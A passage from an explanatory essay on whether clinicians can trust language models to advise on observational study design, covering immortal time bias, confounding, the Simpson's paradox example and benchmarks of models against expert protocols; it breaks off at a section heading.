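# Whether AI assistants should be trusted to support study design decisions in clinical and public-health research

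## Study design decisions and where a language model enters them

In an observational study, investigators record what happens to people without assigning their treatment or exposure. Clinicians and public-health workers rely on such studies when a randomised trial, in which treatment is assigned by chance, would take too long, cost too much or be unethical. Investigators make study design decisions before they calculate anything. They decide who is eligible, when follow-up starts, what to compare and what to adjust for, and what the study can show depends on these choices. Many investigators are non-specialist researchers, meaning clinicians, public-health workers and students without training in epidemiology or statistics. Some now take their design questions to a language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text or code from written instructions.

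A hospital physician with the records of several thousand patients admitted with COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 might ask a chatbot how to test whether corticosteroids saved lives. In *Comparison of a Target Trial Emulation Framework vs Cox Regression*, Hoffman, Schenck and colleagues (2022) analysed such records for 3298 patients at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital in ten ways modelled on published studies. Each analysis gave a hazard ratio, roughly the death rate in treated patients divided by the rate in untreated ones, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. The ratios ranged from 0.50, a halving of mortality, to 1.08, no benefit. Nine of the analyses used the same regression method and differed only in their rules for counting patients as treated and for dropping them or ending their follow-up, yet their ratios still ranged from 0.50 to 1.05.

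As a benchmark, a World Health Organization analysis of seven randomised trials found an odds ratio for death of 0.66, a clear benefit. Hoffman and colleagues came close to that estimate, at 0.73, with an eleventh analysis designed to imitate a trial. That analysis also used a more flexible statistical method, so the close match is not due to design alone. Still, with the one-line question, the physician is in effect asking the chatbot to choose among these designs.

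### From the question to the interpretation

Researchers can imitate a trial through a procedure called target trial emulation. They first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, then map each part of it onto the data they have. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) lists the parts of the protocol: the eligibility criteria, the treatment strategies, how people are assigned to them, the outcome, the start and end of follow-up, and the causal contrast, meaning which two results the researcher will compare.

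Writing the protocol forces the researcher to specify the question. Hoffman and colleagues turned "Do steroids save lives?" into a comparison of 28-day mortality under two policies, one giving six days of steroids if and when a hospital patient becomes severely short of oxygen and the other never giving them. Some questions have to change more than that. *Target trial emulation*, a guide for researchers without much background in causal methods, gives the example of the effect of a high body mass index on heart disease. Researchers can't assign people a body mass index, so they have to ask about the effect of a diet, a drug or an operation instead. A clinician can ask a language model to turn a vague question into a protocol, or to suggest the hypothesis itself, a use that *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Hypothesis Generation in Childhood Asthma* explores.

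Eligibility, the next decision, must not depend on anything learned after treatment begins. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a comparison of one-knee with staged two-knee replacement that included only patients who supplied follow-up data at 12 months. If the type of operation affects who responds, and lasting pain affects both response and function, the comparison is biased before the analysis begins. Including people who have already taken a drug for years causes a related problem, because those it harmed early are missing from the study. An observational study of hormone therapy included such long-term users and found less heart disease among users. A later randomised trial found more, as did a re-analysis of the observational data that compared women starting the therapy with women not starting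 it. The clinician can ask a language model to draft inclusion and exclusion criteria and translate them into a database's diagnosis and drug codes. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* lists both as elements of drug-study design, along with time windows and the definition of exposure.

Time zero is the moment when eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up should coincide. In a trial, that moment is randomisation. An analyst working from hospital records has to choose it, and could use admission, the first drop in oxygen or the first dose. Patients who never took the drug have no first dose, and *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* notes that researchers sometimes set the starting date for non-users incorrectly. A clinician can ask a language model which date to use, but it is probably more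 useful to describe the whole design and ask whether any step uses information from after time zero.

Researchers also need to specify the treatments being compared, including dose and duration, and whether the alternative is no drug or another drug. Another drug is often the fairer comparison because both groups then had a reason to be treated. Outcomes need care too, because an estimate can depend on how the analysis handles patients who leave hospital. Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness*, estimated the probability of death in hospital for 478 patients in Barcelona. A standard survival curve, which in effect assumes that discharged patients run the same risk as those still in hospital, gave an estimate of 55.3%. The estimate fell to 38.1% when the analysis treated discharge home and transfer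 elsewhere as events in their own right. Language models can propose comparison groups and outcomes as well, and *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* tests them on these choices with multiple-choice questions, though for trials and not for observational studies.

Next, the researcher chooses which variables to adjust for. Sicker patients are more likely to get steroids and more likely to die, so severity is a confounder, a common cause of exposure and outcome that can create or distort an association between them. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*. People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because money and education lead to both books and dental care. A mediator lies on the path from exposure to outcome. If steroids save lives by improving oxygen levels, the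 oxygen level after the first dose is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Restricting a study to people who share that effect can make the two variables look related when neither influences the other.

Data alone do not reveal what role each variable plays. Researchers therefore draw a causal diagram (a directed acyclic graph), in which arrows show which variables they assume cause which others. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. In the steroid study, the oxygen level was difficult to handle because one day's reading influences the next treatment decision, and the treatment influences later readings. Ordinary regression handles this loop badly. A team of lung specialists, intensive-care doctors and microbiologists chose the confounders for Hoffman and colleagues. A clinician without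 such a team can ask a language model to list the common causes, draw the diagram, or calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result away (the E-value).

All of this belongs in a statistical analysis plan, the written specification of cohort, variables, models and checks that researchers make before they run the analysis. Regulators require such plans for trials of new drugs. The case for a plan is much the same in observational studies. *DEBATE-statistical analysis plans for observational studies* argues that without one, readers have grounds to suspect selective reporting. The plan should also match the kind of research question. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* reports that 8 of 23 tuberculosis studies with a clear aim used a statistical approach that did not fit it, for instance by choosing variables that predict the outcome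 when the aim was to find a cause. A language model can draft the plan and then the code. *From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one to automate the coding step for target trial emulation. An agent, a language model that can also take actions, can then run the code and revise it over many steps.

The last step is to interpret the result. A common mistake is to read every coefficient in a regression table as the effect of its variable, when the researcher chose the adjustments to suit only one of them. A clinician can ask a language model to draft the discussion, or to judge how credible someone else's published association is, as *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* did with 30 cohort studies. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026), in *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, describe this sort of research as a series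 of cognitive tasks that humans carry out or at least oversee. Language models can now be used in each of these tasks.

### A worked example of immortal time

A wrong time zero can make a useless drug look beneficial. Suppose a drug has no effect and patients die after discharge at a rate of 20 per 100 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. One hundred patients start the drug six months after discharge, and the researcher follows them for one more year. About 18 are expected to die in that year (100 × (1 − e^−0.2)). Because patients who die stop contributing time, the group supplies about 91 person-years. Eighteen deaths over 91 person-years is about 20 per 100, which matches the true rate.

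Now suppose the researcher counts follow-up from discharge, perhaps because that is the date in the dataset, and labels everyone who ever took the drug as treated. This adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 person-years to the treated group. Nobody in the group could have died in that time, because a patient who died in month three never started the drug and so was not counted as treated. The deaths stay at 18 while the person-years rise to 141, so the rate drops to 12.9 per 100 person-years and the useless drug appears to cut mortality by about 36%.

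Epidemiologists call those 50 person-years immortal time. The bias can grow if patients who die before starting the drug are counted as untreated. For 100 patients to be alive at six months, about 110 or 111 must have been due to receive the drug at discharge, and the 10 or 11 who died first are added to the untreated group. If that group otherwise holds 100 patients followed for the same 18 months, adding them raises its death rate from 20 to about 27.6. The treated group's rate of 12.9 then appears to be a reduction of more than half. The researcher can avoid the error by starting the clock at the first dose, with a matching start date for the comparison group, or by counting the first six months as untreated time.

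The same thing happens with real data. In the Barcelona records, Martinuka and colleagues got a hazard ratio for death in hospital of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.93) when they counted treated patients as treated from admission, and 0.79 (0.59 to 1.06) when they counted them as treated only from the day treatment began. Many readers would take the first result as proof that the drug works and the second as a failure to show it. Hansford and colleagues report a larger change for an ovarian cancer chemotherapy, from 0.56 with immortal time to 1.12 without it, and the second figure is in line with the trial. For statins, they contrast an early odds ratio of 0.23 for lung cancer among long-term users with a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer in a later target trial emulation. The early analysis also included existing users, so immortal time was not its only flaw.

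No software flags any of this. The program prints 12.9 just as it would print 20, so the mistake is a silent error, one that produces a plausible-looking result without a warning or crash. Target trial emulation guards only against timing errors. An unrecorded confounder or a wrongly recorded diagnosis distorts a well-timed study as much as a badly timed one.

### How often researchers get these decisions wrong

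The design of published research is far from perfect, so it would be unfair to judge a chatbot's advice against a perfect design. In *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments*, Yaacoub, Porcher and colleagues examined 200 reports from the summer of 2022 and found a possible bias from misaligned time points in 70% of them. (Hansford and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of over 75%, but its abstract gives 70%.) Immortal time affected 42% of the reports, eligibility criteria applied after treatment 32%, the inclusion of existing users 24% and the classification of treatment 23%. Only 3% had an available protocol. The reviewers judged designs and did not re-run analyses, so some of the studies open to bias may still have reached the right answers. On the other hand, the reviewers had already excluded reports with no comparison group or no attempt to deal with confounding,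 so the sample leaves out some of the weakest work.

Causal diagrams are reported little better, even in journals with strong methodological expectations. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) covers 72 diagrams from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 36% of the diagrams, the study stated that they were drawn at the design stage. For 70%, it gave no indication of what supported the arrows, and it reported expert input for 15%. Some researchers may have done this work without reporting it.

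In 54% of the analyses, the variables adjusted for did not match what the study's own diagram implied. Of the 67 diagrams that identified confounders, 19 came with an analysis that left some of them out, mostly because the data were missing. It is harder to excuse the 23 analyses that adjusted for variables the diagram gave no reason to include. In 16 of those, the variables were in the diagram but were not confounders. Deng and Du did not measure how much these departures changed the results.

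A language model could therefore make many mistakes and still do as well as published papers. Whether that is good enough depends on what the clinician would have done without the model. A clinician working alone may well do worse than published papers, and one who can consult a methodologist may do better. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* cites a review in which papers confused prediction with causation less often when their listed affiliations included an epidemiology department. That finding is also observational and has obvious confounders.

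### What "trust" can mean here

A physician who trusts a chatbot's study design may simply believe that its advice is usually right. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's protocols or lists of confounders with those of experts, and the result will depend on the model, the question and how much the physician mentions. For example, a chatbot is unlikely to warn about immortal time bias if the physician doesn't mention that patients started the drug at different times.

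Trust can also rest on the expectation that somebody will catch the errors. Whether anyone does depends on people and procedures as well as on the model, and the record is not encouraging. The timing problems that Yaacoub and colleagues found in their sample of 200 published reports had passed whatever checks authors, reviewers and editors made. When the advice comes from a chatbot, the first person to check it is the user, who asked for help because the subject was unfamiliar. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong and the user could have rejected it. Measuring it takes experiments with people, because accuracy scores don't show whether users catch the errors. A model that gives good advice nine times in ten may do more harm than a less accurate one if its users have stopped checking.

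Finally, trusting advice can mean counting on someone to answer for it. A statistician who recommends the wrong time zero has an employer, a reputation and often a name on the paper. A chatbot has none of these, so if its design goes wrong, responsibility has to fall on the physician, the hospital, the journal or the company that sells the model. Better accuracy would make such failures less frequent, but it would not settle which of these parties should be responsible for them.

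## Arguments about whether design advice can be trusted at all

One argument for asking a language model about study design is that people with the necessary expertise are scarce. Alaa, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies*, argue that investigators know about confounding and immortal time in general but find them hard to spot in a particular study. Spotting them takes knowledge of medicine, epidemiology, statistics, the database and sometimes the regulator's rules. Few people know all of that, and few clinicians can assemble a team that does. Language models learn from text in all these fields, so a model might supply some of the criticism that such a team would offer.

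### The proposed co-pilot

Alaa and colleagues model their system on GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. The researcher enters a causal question, such as whether a drug raises the risk of a later adverse event, and says where the data come from. The system then looks up regulators' guidance on such studies and follows a framework such as target trial emulation or the Causal Roadmap, a step-by-step procedure for specifying a causal question, its assumptions and its analysis. Developers could write the framework's steps into the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

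Next, the researcher and the model work out eligibility, treatment, outcome, time zero and follow-up. The model criticises the draft and can search the web or write analysis code. It also documents each choice and its reason, which should make it harder to try many designs and report only the most pleasing one. The model then checks the results for signs of bias. The researcher and the model may also conclude that the available data cannot answer the question. The Causal Roadmap explicitly allows for that conclusion, which a clinician eager to publish may not reach alone. Petersen, Alaa and colleagues describe much the same sequence in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Copilots to Generate Causal Evidence* and call it speculation.

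There is little evidence for the proposal. Alaa and colleagues gave three demonstrations with a preview version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-Vision 0125-Preview). They used carefully chosen prompts to ask it how to frame a study of hormone therapy and heart disease, and its reasoning was sound. They also gave it the full text of a 2004 paper on statins and cancer and asked about immortal time bias by name. GPT-4 pointed to the paper's definition of statin use, which is a plausible source of that bias.

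The third demonstration is the most informative because the appendix shows GPT-4's responses with and without a hint. Alaa and colleagues uploaded a graph from an observational study of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, in which the curves for treated and untreated patients separated on day zero. When they told GPT-4 only to check for residual confounding, it responded that the graph did not contain enough information. They then added a rule that curves separating before the drug could have started working may indicate confounding. With that rule, GPT-4 found the problem and supplied the fact that the drug needs three to five days to act. When they also required a decisive one-sentence answer, GPT-4 replaced its earlier wording about a "potential indication" with a statement that there was evidence of confounding.

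GPT-4's first answer was defensible, but it would not have alerted anyone to the problem. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answers were generic without cues about what might be wrong, and that it may have memorised published discussions of these studies. The demonstrations therefore support only the claim that a model can help someone who already suspects what is wrong. A clinician who has never heard of immortal time can't provide the cue. Standing instructions to the model could provide it, but Alaa and colleagues did not test a complete system that works this way.

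Training a model specifically to advise on study design is also difficult, because many of the published studies it would learn from are flawed and nobody has a large collection of good conversations on the subject. Alaa and colleagues suggest using peer reviews as a training signal. That would help only as far as the reviews are good, and peer reviewers let through the timing problems that Yaacoub and colleagues counted.

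Other groups have since built similar systems. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes EmulatRx, in which a "Clinician" agent checks whether a trial design makes medical sense and a "Statistician" agent estimates from patient records how a treatment might perform. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose, criticise and revise a protocol. The system turns the protocol's causal assumptions into tests before the analysis begins. Such tests can show that an analysis would fail if an assumption were false, but not that the assumption is true of the patients in the study.

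### The case against giving a model the decision

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, take a much stricter position on causal discovery, a related task in which an algorithm searches for the causal diagram that best fits a dataset. They hold that a language model should not influence whether an arrow exists or which way it points, even by supplying a prior guess that the algorithm weighs against the data.

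They start from how a language model generates text. It assigns a probability to each word given all the words before it:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A causal diagram breaks up a probability so that each variable depends only on its direct causes. Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. A language model describing this, by contrast, still uses the word "rained" when it predicts the words about walking. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models learn correlations between words and have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

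This argument is not enough to establish its conclusion. The first formula describes words in a text, and the causal diagram describes variables in a population, but a text can still contain correct causal knowledge, and a model can reproduce it.

The experiments are harder to dismiss, though they used old models. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Falcon-40B on passages that describe causes and effects. Some models did much worse when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, and all did worse when unrelated material separated the two. In another test, the models had to say which of three variables were related, based on simulated records. They did about as well as guessing when the numbers had many significant digits. On 14 benchmark diagrams, showing GPT-4o the data as well as the variable names raised its score on five and lowered it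 on nine. An agent can avoid some of these problems by passing the numbers to statistical software. *CausalDS* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 and Fable, on causal questions with data.

Wu and colleagues also explain why so many other papers report good results. The prompts often state the causal links that the model should find, so the model only has to repeat them. This is a fair objection to claims that models discover causal links. But a clinician planning the steroid study wants to hear the reasons doctors already know for giving steroids, and a model that repeats them is still useful.

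The paper concludes that a model may suggest where the algorithm should start searching, propose changes to a draft diagram and help remove loops, but that statistical scores or tests must settle the final diagram. Wu and colleagues' own method does not fully follow this rule, because the model removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related before the search begins. Unless a later step restores such a pair, the model has in effect ruled out an arrow between the two variables.

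*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter limit that suits study design better. Agents may inspect data, retrieve background information and explain what a method assumes, but they should not supply causal arrows, priors or conclusions. Those rest on data, formal algorithms, explicit assumptions and the decisions of users or subject experts. Including users and experts matters because many design decisions could not be handed to an algorithm.

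### One table, two correct answers

An invented dataset covers 200 hospital patients, half of whom received a drug. It records whether each patient's level of a blood marker of organ damage was low or high, but not when the laboratory measured it.

| Marker | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| High | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
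| All patients | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| Standardised to equal groups | 25% | 32.5% |

Treated patients died less often within each marker group but more often overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The last row shows what the risks would be if half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients had low markers and the rest had high markers. For the treated, that is (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%, and for the untreated, (15% + 50%) / 2 = 32.5%.

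Suppose the laboratory measured the marker on admission and doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with organ damage. The marker is then a confounder. If it is the only one, the researcher should adjust for it, and the drug lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points.

Now suppose doctors chose whom to treat in effect by chance, and the laboratory measured the marker a week after treatment. The drug itself damaged organs, so 80% of treated patients ended up with a high marker, against 20% of the others. Adjusting for the marker would hide this damage. The researcher should compare the crude risks, which are 34% with treatment and 22% without, so the drug raises mortality by 12 percentage points. If treated patients had kept the untreated group's mix of markers, their risk would have been 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, which is lower than the untreated group's. The organ damage raises it to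 34%.

Every number in the table is the same in both stories, so adding more patients would not help tell them apart. In both stories, for example, 40% of all patients are treated and have a high marker. In the confounder story, half the patients have a high marker and 80% of those get the drug. In the organ-damage story, half get the drug and 80% of those develop a high marker. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) makes the general point that causal diagrams of these two kinds can produce exactly the same data. The safeguard that Wu and colleagues propose therefore fails here, because the standard scores it relies on would rate the two diagrams equally.

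D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four small datasets that show how easily an analyst can go wrong. In all four, the unadjusted estimate of the exposure's effect is 1, and a third variable has a correlation of 0.7 with the exposure. Adjusting for that variable lowers the estimate to 0.50 in one dataset, which is correct because the variable is a confounder. In another, the same adjustment gives 0.55, but the true effect is 1 because the variable is a collider and should not be adjusted for.

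Knowing when variables were measured helps a great deal in deciding which to adjust for. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that adjusting only for values measured before the exposure gives the right answer in three of their four datasets. In the fourth, one hidden factor influences both the adjustment variable and the exposure, and another influences both that variable and the outcome. Adjusting then gives an estimated effect of 0.88 when the true effect is 1, though they note that this exact pattern is probably rare in practice.

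The timing rule can also exclude a variable that should be adjusted for. In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, Arah (2008) considers the effect of birth weight on adult blood pressure. Current weight comes decades after birth weight, so the timing rule rules out adjusting for it. But if some genetic factor influences both weights, and current weight affects blood pressure, adjusting for current weight removes the confounding. Still, the timing rule is good advice for a non-specialist researcher, and a language model can easily give it.

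This argument applies equally to a language model and to a professor of statistics who sees only the table, though it is sometimes taken as a reason not to ask a model at all. Both need information from outside the data. A model's training data may cover how the drug works, and the clinician may know when the hospital runs the blood test. A good adviser would ask about that timing before recommending anything. One worry is that models give an answer when they should hold back. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that models are substantially less likely to withhold a causal judgement on weak evidence when the question is phrased as a request for practical advice. Clinicians usually phrase their design questions that way.

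### Bias that comes with the data

Now suppose the marker was a confounder but the hospital never recorded it. The researcher has only the overall figures, 34% against 22%. A perfect adviser could usefully warn that organ damage on admission probably influenced both treatment and death, but that warning would not let anyone calculate the 25% and 32.5%.

Issa Dahabreh, Robert Yeh and Piersilvio De Bartolomeis raised this problem in a September 2025 *NEJM AI* editorial on TRIALSCOPE, a system that uses language models to extract patient data from medical records and then simulates trials with that data. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) reports that the system simulated 11 lung cancer trials, and that its results were statistically equivalent to the published hazard ratio in all nine trials that had one. According to Schneider, Dahabreh and colleagues nevertheless objected that the simulations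 had not done enough about unmeasured confounders, and wrote that high-stakes decisions may still require direct trial evidence.

In Harvard Chan School's *New Publication in NEJM AI*, De Bartolomeis says the main takeaway is that AI tools can greatly speed up target trial emulation and the design of trials. But extracting information faster cannot recover a reason for treatment that no doctor wrote down.

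TRIALSCOPE's nine matches out of nine are real evidence in its favour, but they come from questions that trials had already answered. The system also simulated a trial that had stopped for lack of patients. It predicted a benefit and passed five diagnostic tests, but no finished trial exists to compare with the prediction. In an editorial that Schneider describes, David Ouyang and Jeffrey Drazen doubted whether the success would carry over from cancer to conditions such as asthma or headache, where diagnosis and outcome are more subjective. They also pointed out that the results would be hard to confirm in fields with few good trials. Clinicians have the most reason to rely on observational studies in those fields.

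Researchers can check for hidden confounding indirectly. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends analysing a treatment that experts know has no effect, since an apparent effect would reveal bias. It also recommends calculations similar to the E-value. A language model can propose both checks and write the code. Neither check can prove that no confounder is missing, and the paper advises treating the study's results as hypotheses even when the checks go well.

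### When asking a model reduces errors

A model doesn't have to be right all the time to be worth asking. Suppose its design advice is wrong with probability *e*, and a reviewer, who may be the user, catches a share *d* of the errors. Then a proportion *e*(1 − *d*) of designs go ahead with an error from the model. If the same user working without the model makes an error with probability *u*, asking reduces errors when

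*e*(1 − *d*) < *u*.

All the numbers below are invented.

| User | Unaided error rate *u* | Model error rate *e* | Share caught *d* | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who checks closely | 5% | 30% | 90% | 3% |
| Expert who checks casually | 5% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Novice | 50% | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Novice who asks vague questions | 50% | 60% | 20% | 48% |

With these figures, the expert has little to gain from asking the model, and benefits only by catching more than 1 − 0.05/0.30, or about 83%, of its errors. The novice would benefit even without catching any, because the model is wrong less often than the novice is, but nearly one design in four would still be flawed. If the novice could instead consult a methodologist and get the error rate down to 10%, using the model alone would be the worse choice.

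Given how GPT-4 handled the Paxlovid graph without a hint, the scenario in the last row is a real possibility. An error rate measured with expertly written prompts may be far lower than the rate a novice would see. Benchmarks can estimate *e* if they use the questions clinicians actually ask. Alaa and colleagues call for user studies and randomised trials of co-pilots, which could estimate *d*. They expect people's reliance on a model to depend on even small design choices, such as whether it presents a criticism as a suggestion or a firm warning.

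The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so an age limit that is slightly too wide counts as much as a wrong time zero that makes a harmful drug look beneficial. If the model's rare errors are serious, a user could make fewer mistakes with it and still do more harm. Alaa and colleagues mention that convincing but wrong advice could lead to missed safety signals for drugs already on the market.

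Reviewing a model's advice helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose one model is wrong 30% of the time and a second model reviews its advice. If the second catches 70% of the errors, wrong advice still gets through in 9% of cases. If both have learned the same bad habit from the same published papers, the second may catch none, and the figure stays at 30%. Shared errors can also spread across studies. Ten teams that take the same wrong advice may publish ten results that agree, and readers may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

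Checking advice takes time, and a reviewer can reject good advice. An expert who needs a day to verify a protocol might have written a better one in the same time. For novices, the time saved may be the bigger problem, because they could complete more studies and produce more flawed ones even if their error rate falls. For example, a clinician who finishes two studies alone, with a 50% error rate, produces one flawed study on average. If the same clinician finishes ten with the model's help, with a 24% error rate, the average rises to 2.4.

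## Tests of design advice against expert protocols

Researchers can measure how often a model's design advice is wrong by asking it to design a study that experts have already designed, then comparing the two designs. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen did this for drug research in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*. They posted the first version in April 2026 and published a revision in September that dropped one of the original conclusions.

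### Nine questions about 46 protocols

The protocols came from three public collections. Sixteen were from DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's network for research on patient records, and 15 were for other studies in a catalogue that the agency runs with national regulators. The remaining 15 came from Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring drug safety.

Two of the researchers extracted each protocol's answers to nine questions. The questions covered the type of study, the index date (usually time zero), the eligibility criteria and the period for checking them, the exposure, the outcome, the follow-up, and the variables to adjust for and the period for measuring them. In a separate task, the models had to translate diagnoses and drugs into the codes that databases use.

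Zhang and colleagues compared two large general-purpose models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and DeepSeek-R1, with medical versions of two much smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-1.5B.

The researchers questioned all four models using least-to-most prompting, a method from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It breaks a hard problem into smaller ones, which the model solves in order, with earlier answers included in later questions. The researchers chose the steps themselves. They first gave the model the study's title and asked it to list possible designs, pick one and justify the choice. The next prompt included that choice and asked for an index date. When the model later listed the variables to adjust for, it relied on its own definitions of exposure and outcome. An early mistake can therefore spoil later answers, and the researchers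 saw occasional very low scores that fit this pattern.

They also tried active prompting with GPT-4o. Those prompts gave the model the role of a drug epidemiologist and a list of requirements, and some included a worked example.

GPT-4o then graded every answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (highly accurate) by comparing it with the protocol. With least-to-most prompting, GPT-4o's own answers had a median score of 4 on eight of the nine questions for the European catalogue protocols. Across all protocols, the median was 4 for the large models and 3 for the small ones. Scores were lower and less stable for the DARWIN EU protocols, especially on outcomes and follow-up. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer's reasoning matched the experts'. If "partly agree" counts as a failure, the large models passed 63.7% of the time and the small ones 19.2%.

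Zhang and colleagues counted 189 cases in which the small models produced irrelevant questions of their own, 105 answers with no justification, 36 overlong answers and 11 that did not follow the procedure. A clinician would notice most of these failures immediately. The large models' mistakes are probably more dangerous because their answers are fluent and look competent. The results also give clinicians no reason to prefer a small model just because it has had medical training. They don't show that medical training makes a model worse, since the models differed in size and in many other ways.

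In the April version, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the style of prompt strongly influenced performance. In the September version, they reported no significant difference between the two styles when GPT-4o answered under both (p = 0.93). The main test did not include plain questions, but in a trial run on three protocols, GPT-4o's scores with plain questions were within 0.04 points of its scores with elaborate prompts. Clinicians probably don't need to learn a special prompting technique.

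All the models did badly at choosing codes. The best agreement in the April version was 28.6%, for DeepSeek-R1 on ATC codes, which classify drugs. The next best was 22.2%, for GPT-4o on HCPCS codes, which American insurers use for procedures and supplies. In the September version, 113 of 477 attempts matched the protocol. In 268 of the 364 failures, the model left out codes that the experts had listed. Another 62 failures arose mostly because the model gave standard identifiers where the protocol used a different numbering system. Excluding those 62, still only 27% of attempts matched.

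Missing codes can change a study's result. If a code list for heart attack lacks half the relevant codes, the database search misses patients who had a heart attack and counts them as healthy, again with no sign of an error. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking codes against curated dictionaries or fixed rules instead of relying on the model's text.

### What a match with the protocol can show

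The median of 4 out of 5 offers limited reassurance because most of these protocols did not involve the hardest design problems. Eighteen concerned how patients use drugs and 15 concerned how common or serious a disease is. Such studies can often describe a population without estimating what a treatment does. Eleven protocols concerned drug safety and only two concerned effectiveness, the subject of the physician's steroid question. Immortal time is mostly a problem when researchers compare treated with untreated patients.

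The models received only the protocol's title and, under least-to-most prompting, their own earlier answers. A clinician could tell a model much more, which might improve its advice. But some titles contain part of the answer. One begins "An Observational, Cross-Sectional Survey", which makes the type of study easy to name.

Comparing answers with a registered protocol also penalises good alternatives. Two competent epidemiologists might choose different follow-up periods for the same question, but a model would lose points for choosing a different period from the protocol's. It would also gain points for repeating a flaw in the protocol. One of the active prompts told GPT-4o to flag possible sources of immortal time bias. Such a warning would be very useful to a novice, but a grader looking for a match with the protocol has no reason to reward it. This may be one reason the two prompting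 styles scored about the same.

The grading also raises doubts, because GPT-4o graded all the models' answers, including its own. To check for favouritism, the two researchers who had extracted the protocol answers reviewed a sample of 347 grades without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with each other and with GPT-4o every time. This is evidence against favouritism, but perfect agreement on hundreds of five-point grades is unusual, and independent experts would have been a stronger check.

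The study's rule for acceptable agreement was also lenient, because it allowed scores to differ by one point. Two graders scoring at random would meet that standard 52% of the time, since 13 of the 25 possible pairs are equal or adjacent. The rule does not change the medians, but it inflates any measure of agreement based on it.

Finally, the models may have seen some of the protocols in training. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, and 42 of the 46 protocols date from 2023 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with newer protocols. They conclude that the models can help draft parts of a design for a qualified epidemiologist to review, but are not reliable enough to design studies alone. That seems right, though the scores don't show how often a model's design would give the wrong answer about a drug, because an answer that scores 4 might contain either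 a harmless difference in wording or a misplaced time zero.

### Designing randomised trials

*Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo-Preview on 20 trials, ten with results in leading journals and ten from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. All were published or registered after January 2024, and the model's training data ended in December 2023, which reduces the risk that it had memorised them. The researchers gave the model each trial's title, summary, phase, design, condition and treatment, and asked it to fill in the rest. Two clinicians compared its answers with the real designs.

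| Element of the design | Agreement with the real trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment and control groups | 93% |
| Recruitment (age and sex) | 88% |
| Eligibility criteria | 55% |
| Outcomes and when to measure them | 53% |
| Overall | 72% |

The 93% is not very informative, because the model was given the treatment. Without that row, the average of the other three falls to 65%. The eligibility figure is also generous, because it is the share of the model's own criteria that matched the real trial, and criteria the model left out did not lower it. If researchers scored an observational design this way, a model that failed to exclude people already taking the drug could still get a perfect score.

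Some of the mismatches, though, were probably reasonable alternatives. The two clinicians also rated the designs from 1 to 3 on qualities such as safety, clinical accuracy and inclusiveness. The model's designs averaged above 2 on every quality, close to the scores of the real designs. One rater was a pharmacist and the other an anaesthetist, so these ratings are better evidence about clinical sense than about statistics. Random assignment in a trial also removes much of the confounding that an observational design must address.

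### Causal traps, with and without hints

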